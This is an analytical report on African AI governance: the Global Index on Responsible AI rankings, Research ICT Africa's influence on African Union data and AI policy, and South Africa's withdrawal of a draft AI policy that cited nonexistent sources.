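The Global Center on AI Governance's summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, ranks Nigeria first in Africa with a score of 45.93, followed by Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43) and Benin (37.01). Morocco is the only other African country above the world average.

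Press accounts are less reliable on South Africa. Ground News' summary in *Africa* gives it a score of 29.68 and ranks it second on the continent. The score may be right, but South Africa can rank no higher than seventh, because all six countries in GCG's list are ahead of it.

Nigeria ranked 80th in 2024 with a score of 7.21, and ICIR's *Nigeria tops Africa’s AI ranking* quotes a ministerial aide calling its rise since then "a remarkable improvement". The higher rank probably reflects real work, since Nigeria went from well below the world average to well above it, but a sixfold rise in the score does not mean that Nigeria governs AI six times as well.

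GCG changed the measure between editions. It replaced the three groups of topics with five, and the pillars are now AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The average score rose from just under 20 for the 138 scores published in 2024 to about 35 in 2026, but scores at the top fell. The Netherlands dropped from 86.16 to 69.58, although Dutch rules are unlikely to have weakened, since the EU's AI Act came into force between the two editions.

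A safer comparison is GCG's count of the topics that national frameworks cover. The average per country rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the global North. The South's average grew faster in percentage terms, by 88% against 35%, but the North added more topics per country, so the absolute gap widened. RIA's gender gaps are harder to interpret for the same reason, since relative and absolute changes can point in different directions.

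### Paper, poverty and the designers' reply

One worry about GIRAI is that governments can earn points by publishing documents, since the first edition counted strategies and guidelines as frameworks, just as it did laws. Adams and colleagues wrote that the index does not measure how far AI systems in use meet responsible-AI standards, what large technology companies do in each country, or the quality of the frameworks it counts. Their leading finding was that AI governance "does not translate into responsible AI". Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, 79% had a national AI strategy.

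For the second edition, GCG distinguished more clearly between having a framework and implementing it. Researchers looked for evidence of implementation such as budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring. They found some implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework worldwide, and in 45% of cases in the global South. The distinction is an improvement, but implementation is still a weaker test than enforcement, because a ministry can set up an oversight body, fund it and hold a consultation without anyone stopping a harmful system or compensating a victim.

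Kenya and Ghana rank third and fourth in Africa, yet GCG documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI in both, as well as in Uganda. A high rank evidently does not mean that a government has stopped dangerous uses of AI. It also does not measure how much useful AI a country has, as Whitehead (2026) notes in the headline of *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025), another scorecard, gives some support to the worry that AI strategies exist only on paper. It rated 20 African countries on a twelve-point scale that included funding, law and monitoring. Over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest. Egypt also does well in GIRAI, but Ethiopia is not among the six African countries above GIRAI's world average, so a country's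 rank depends a good deal on which scorecard is used.

The other main objection is that the first edition's coefficient counted against poor states. Suppose a rich country and a poor one pass the same AI law and each earns a raw score of 50. If their coefficients were 0.9 and 0.4, the adjusted scores would be 45 and 20. The designers reply that the adjustment shows more precisely how effective the evidence is in each country. This is reasonable and matches RIA's view that rights depend on working institutions.

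But Adams and colleagues also say the overall score can be used to compare countries' "efforts", and the coefficient is a mistake for that purpose because a poor government may have tried just as hard. Publishing scores with and without the adjustment would let readers separate effort from likely protection. The 2026 pillar for enabling conditions could raise the same problem. Adams and colleagues do warn against reading low scores as neglect, since governments will naturally give AI rules a lower priority where few people use AI.

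The Global Center on AI Governance apologised in its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) for an inaccurate map in the first edition, which appeared beside an example of Palestine's work on AI ethics. It called the error purely technical and promised a revised report. The correction did not change any scores.

### Which is scarcest?

Written rules seem less scarce than access or enforcement, provided that non-binding rules count. GCG found 170 cases in which a framework in one of the 39 African countries covered one of its policy topics. Only 21% were legally enforceable, or about 36 cases, which is fewer than one per country. African governments had acted on 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but on only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. These percentages are less precise than they look, since 19 cases out of 29 would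 give the first figure. The difference is still large, and it makes sense because training courses are easier to run than investigations, and more popular.

GCG found that African civil society groups mostly raise awareness, build skills and collaborate. Fewer work on accountability and oversight, where they might make up for weak regulators.

Nigeria and South Africa show that internet access and AI rules need not go together. Nigeria leads the continent in GIRAI, but more than half its adults were offline in 2022, its gender gap was 54%, and only 13% of its microenterprises used the internet for business. South Africa had almost closed its gender gap in basic access and had the most connected small businesses of the four countries with figures, yet it ranks no higher than seventh in the index.

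Lack of access is probably the main limit on who benefits from AI, and on these figures skills matter at least as much as infrastructure. Weak enforcement does more than lack of access to limit who is protected from AI's harms. The same person can face both problems. A woman in rural Uganda who has never been online cannot use a chatbot to improve her business, but a government algorithm can still refuse her a benefit. Only 18% of the countries in GIRAI require their governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, so she may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

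## Influence on the African Union, governments and global forums

RIA wants African governments to write and enforce fairer rules for data and AI. A reasonable test of whether it has helped is whether anyone commissioned its advice, whether its ideas entered the policy text, whether the responsible body adopted that text, and whether governments then acted on it. A think tank can meet the first three criteria without affecting anyone outside the ministries.

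### A commission from the African Union

The strongest example of RIA's influence is the AU Data Policy Framework, which guides national and continental data policy. According to RIA's *African Union Data Policy Framework* (2022), the AU Commission commissioned RIA in 2021 to help a task team draft the framework, with funding from the German development agency GIZ. RIA credits Gillwald with leading the work.

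In the Framework's acknowledgements, the African Union confirms RIA's involvement by thanking it and GIZ for financial and technical support. But it also names 24 other contributors, from bodies including the World Bank, the EU, several UN agencies and the mobile operators' trade association. The Commission also held an online public consultation, and experts from member states commented on drafts. The Executive Council endorsed the Framework in February 2022.

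RIA had a commission and the AU adopted the text, but it is harder to establish how much of the thinking was RIA's. The drafters warn that the opportunities and harms from data will become more unevenly spread without direct policy intervention, which is close to what RIA said about the internet in 2018. They also argue that individual rights such as privacy "will not be sufficient to ensure more equitable and just outcomes", and add social and economic rights, as RIA does in its UN submission. But they take the idea of data as the basis of a new social contract from a 2021 World Bank publication, and three of the contributors worked for the Bank.

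RIA probably shaped the passages on justice, since it was advising the drafters and holds these views, but a resemblance doesn't prove who wrote a particular sentence.

### What the Framework asks of governments

Most data laws deal with personal data. The Framework also covers public, industrial and other non-personal data, because many people can use the same data, such as a rainfall record, without using it up. It calls on governments to publish data in open formats and to give African researchers and entrepreneurs access to non-personal data and some categories of personal data, with safeguards. It also calls for people to be able to move their own data from one company to another.

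Under the African Union's data policy framework, data should cross African borders "as freely as possible", subject to minimum standards and reciprocity. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart point out in their paper, *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, that the framework supports data sovereignty but discourages broad localisation rules, which force companies to keep data inside a country. It would allow localisation for specific categories of data.

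Data justice appears as one of five parts of a trustworthy data system, alongside cybersecurity, cybercrime, data protection and ethics. It is meant to extend protection from individuals to groups and to correct inequalities that digital technology reproduces. King’ori and colleagues also note a warning against relying too heavily on consent, and an interest in data trusts, where a trustee manages data for the people it concerns.

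The Framework gives an example from Kenya, where mobile-money records helped create credit profiles for small farmers. If a lender with such a scheme wanted to expand into Uganda, the Framework would have Uganda let it process Ugandan farmers' records in Nairobi, provided that Kenya protected them to an agreed standard and allowed the same in return. A farmer could take her payment history to a rival lender. The regulator would also have to consider farmers with no mobile-money account, who have no records to score.

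### Will governments use it?

In *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma, who teaches law at Addis Ababa University, found that the Framework offers little to improve data protection at any level. He wrote that more progressive international models already existed, and he expected member states to ignore the Framework as they had ignored the Malabo Convention.

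CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework* (2022) is much more favourable. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation in Kampala, calls the Framework well researched and thinks its greatest strength may be its attention to the limits on what African states can do. It also likes that each country can adapt the text, though this flexibility makes it hard to show that a government has failed to follow the Framework.

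CIPESA nevertheless expected serious obstacles. Some governments shut down the internet during elections or use cybercrime laws against critics, and would not welcome the more progressive recommendations. Money for data was short because national budgets also had to cover food, schools and clinics. Harmonising data systems across borders would be harder still. Uganda's IT authority had tried to move ministries onto a single system, with little success.

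The two reviews differ more in tone than in substance. Yilma judges the Framework as a contribution to privacy, which is only part of its purpose, so his verdict has little bearing on its proposals on competition, trade and public data. CIPESA gives many reasons to think he might be right about whether governments would act.

The comparison with the Malabo Convention now looks a little harsh. The convention entered into force in June 2023, nine years after its adoption, so "slow" may be a better word than "ignored". According to the AU, the number of African countries with a data protection law has also more than doubled in a decade, though that does not show that governments were following the convention.

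The AU's 2024 AI strategy tells member states to base their data-sharing rules on the Framework's recommendations, and proposes an agreement on cross-border data transfers in line with it. Use by national governments is harder to trace, because a ministry can borrow an idea without crediting it. The AI strategy lists six countries that had drafted broad data strategies (Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Sierra Leone and South Africa) but does not link any of these strategies to the Framework.

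RIA later helped the Commission write an implementation plan, which included a tool for assessing each country's capacity and a checklist for monitoring progress. RIA expected the AU to consider endorsing the plan before the end of 2022. The checklist is the most useful part for judging influence because, if the results were published, outsiders could see which governments had changed anything.

### The AI strategy and the people behind it

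RIA has a much weaker claim to have influenced the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. In the acknowledgements, the Commission thanks UNESCO for technical support and names Rachel Adams, Lishan Adam and Linda Bonyo among the contributors. RIA's name appears only once in the document, in the list of abbreviations. Perhaps somebody cut a reference to RIA without updating the list.

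The drafters did not cite RIA even on internet use, which RIA measures in its After Access survey. They took their figures from the International Telecommunication Union and attributed low use to cost, limited skills and a lack of appealing content. RIA's survey findings support the first two explanations, but so does other research.

The version of the Strategy sent out for validation is dated 9 May 2024, a week before GCG launched, so some of Adams's contribution probably predates the new centre. RIA can fairly claim credit for supporting research she could draw on, but not for her advice.

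The same is true of the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The Strategy's drafters wanted it to help with implementation, but it had moved to GCG two months before the Strategy was adopted. RIA lost some of its influence when these people and projects left.

AU officials and a few regular advisers provided more continuity between the AU's data framework and its AI Strategy than any think tank did. Souhila Amazouz coordinated the AU's team for both, and Bonyo, from the Lawyers Hub, contributed to both. RIA's main influence on the Strategy is therefore indirect, through the data framework, which parts of the Strategy rely on.

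The Strategy also has some overlap in substance with RIA's work. It includes procurement standards for "fair, just and inclusive" AI and public registers of the AI systems that governments use. Each register would identify the people a system might affect, list incidents and explain how to complain. The registers would provide some of the traceability that RIA's fellows want, but many other organisations also favour them.

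Expert advice can also be lost between a draft and the final text. The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) recommended effective regulation of AI surveillance, particularly where it compromises the work of rights groups. The adopted version still describes unlawful surveillance as a risk but omits the recommendation. A proposed African Alliance on AI became a coordination mechanism overseen by the AU Commission, and visa-free travel for AI specialists became a vaguer promise to ease their movement. The surveillance change is the most serious because such a rule would restrain the governments that approve AU texts.

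### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

The government of South Africa, where RIA is based, has had trouble producing an AI policy. On 10 April 2026 its communications department published a draft for comment, based on a policy framework from August 2024. The law firm Fasken expected a final version by the end of the 2026/27 financial year (*South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, 2026).

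The draft lasted sixteen days. On 24 April a public benefit organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about at least six nonexistent sources that an AI system had probably invented. Malatsi announced the withdrawal two days later. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The department suspended two senior officials. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

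Malatsi then picked seven experts, including Gillwald, to review the new draft. MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) reports that Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. The other members include a competition lawyer, a privacy lawyer and the co-founder of an African AI company. Gillwald's appointment is independent evidence that the government wanted her advice. It reflects her standing more than RIA's, however, because the minister chose individuals and she had given up her executive role at RIA almost a year earlier.

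Nobody outside the process can yet tell whether the text includes her ideas. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that in September Malatsi promised to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. The public will not see the draft until Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). South Africa may therefore have only a second draft around the time it had planned to finish the policy.

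Parliament has not seen much of the new draft either. In November, officials told its communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). MPs are now considering a dedicated AI Act. A good statute would suit RIA better than another policy document, because RIA wants rights that people can enforce.

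The first draft included a principle of fairness between generations. The wording resembles RIA's, but lawyers and environmentalists have used the same language for decades, so it does not show that RIA influenced the draft.

Elsewhere in the region, RIA's Just AI work has mostly been commentary on what governments have already written. Its analysis of Zambia's strategy came out after the strategy was published, so it could not have shaped the text. It might still affect how Zambia carries out or revises the strategy, and a changed budget, regulation or procurement rule would be a sign of that.

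### The G20 and Geneva

RIA had more access during South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025. RIA says Gillwald advised the government on the G20's task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and on its digital economy working group. It describes itself as the only African knowledge partner across all the priority areas. Gillwald also co-chaired the digital transformation task force of the T20, the group of think tanks that advises the G20. In 2024, she led a team that UNESCO commissioned to write a paper on information integrity for Brazil's G20 presidency.

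These are serious roles, and they suggest that the government valued her advice. But they show access, which is much easier to document than influence. RIA could make a stronger case for its influence by publishing its recommendations beside the G20's final wording and marking what changed. Even then, G20 declarations are not binding, so someone would still have to check what governments did at home.

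RIA's part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, was closer to advocacy. Before the meeting it published *AI Futures* (2026), a collection of articles meant to set an African agenda "rather than arriving at the Dialogue simply to respond" to other people's agendas. The collection makes RIA's usual case for justice, explains how the Dialogue works and sets out a plan for African control over language data. RIA also listed questions from its research fellows and announced that Bonyo would be a thematic chair.

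The explanation of the process may have been the most practical contribution. The AU had complained in its AI strategy that Africans miss global AI meetings because travel is expensive, information is scarce and technical discussions are hard to follow. A guide can help a small delegation prepare, though it doesn't make travel cheaper.

The agenda is evidence only of what RIA wanted from Geneva. Bonyo's position gave an African expert a role in the discussion, but she represents the Lawyers Hub, not RIA. RIA describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussion, so even complete success there would give governments little to adopt.

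### Do continental texts change practice?

The AU can be judged against the timetable in its AI strategy. In 2025 and 2026 the Commission and member states were supposed to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and create an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin only in 2028. This schedule is slow given how much AI has changed since 2024.

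In April 2025, Future Media News (2025) published a statement that the AU was already supporting member states through a five-year implementation plan. The OECD's entry on the strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), was updated in May 2026 and still describes the readiness index and midterm review as planned. Both sources describe intentions and give little information about what ministries have done.

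Yilma and Wodajo find that only a few African states have turned their AI strategies into legislation or other concrete measures. Without that step, they argue, African policymakers would be settling for less than their counterparts in other regions. GCG likewise counted few legally enforceable frameworks on the continent.

This does not mean the continental strategy has failed, since its first phase was largely about producing more strategies. But even the national strategies are weak evidence of the AU's influence. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as countries with national AI policies, and describes South Africa's draft as in line with the AU's call to its members. Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius all had policies before the AU adopted its strategy. South Africa published the framework behind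 its draft only a month after the adoption, so the work must already have been well under way. Zambia's timing is more consistent with AU influence, although its government may have had its own reasons to act.

Continental texts can still be useful in less visible ways. They save small ministries some drafting and let activists quote a government's own commitments back to it. The data framework has also given the AU a foundation for its work on AI, and RIA deserves some of the credit for that.

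However, they are a long way from a regulator stopping a harmful system. The AU plans to rely partly on member states to evaluate their own progress, including their budgets and targets, and governments tend to rate their own work generously. The 2027 review would be more informative if outsiders checked those reports and counted laws, regulators with funding, and enforcement decisions separately from published strategies.
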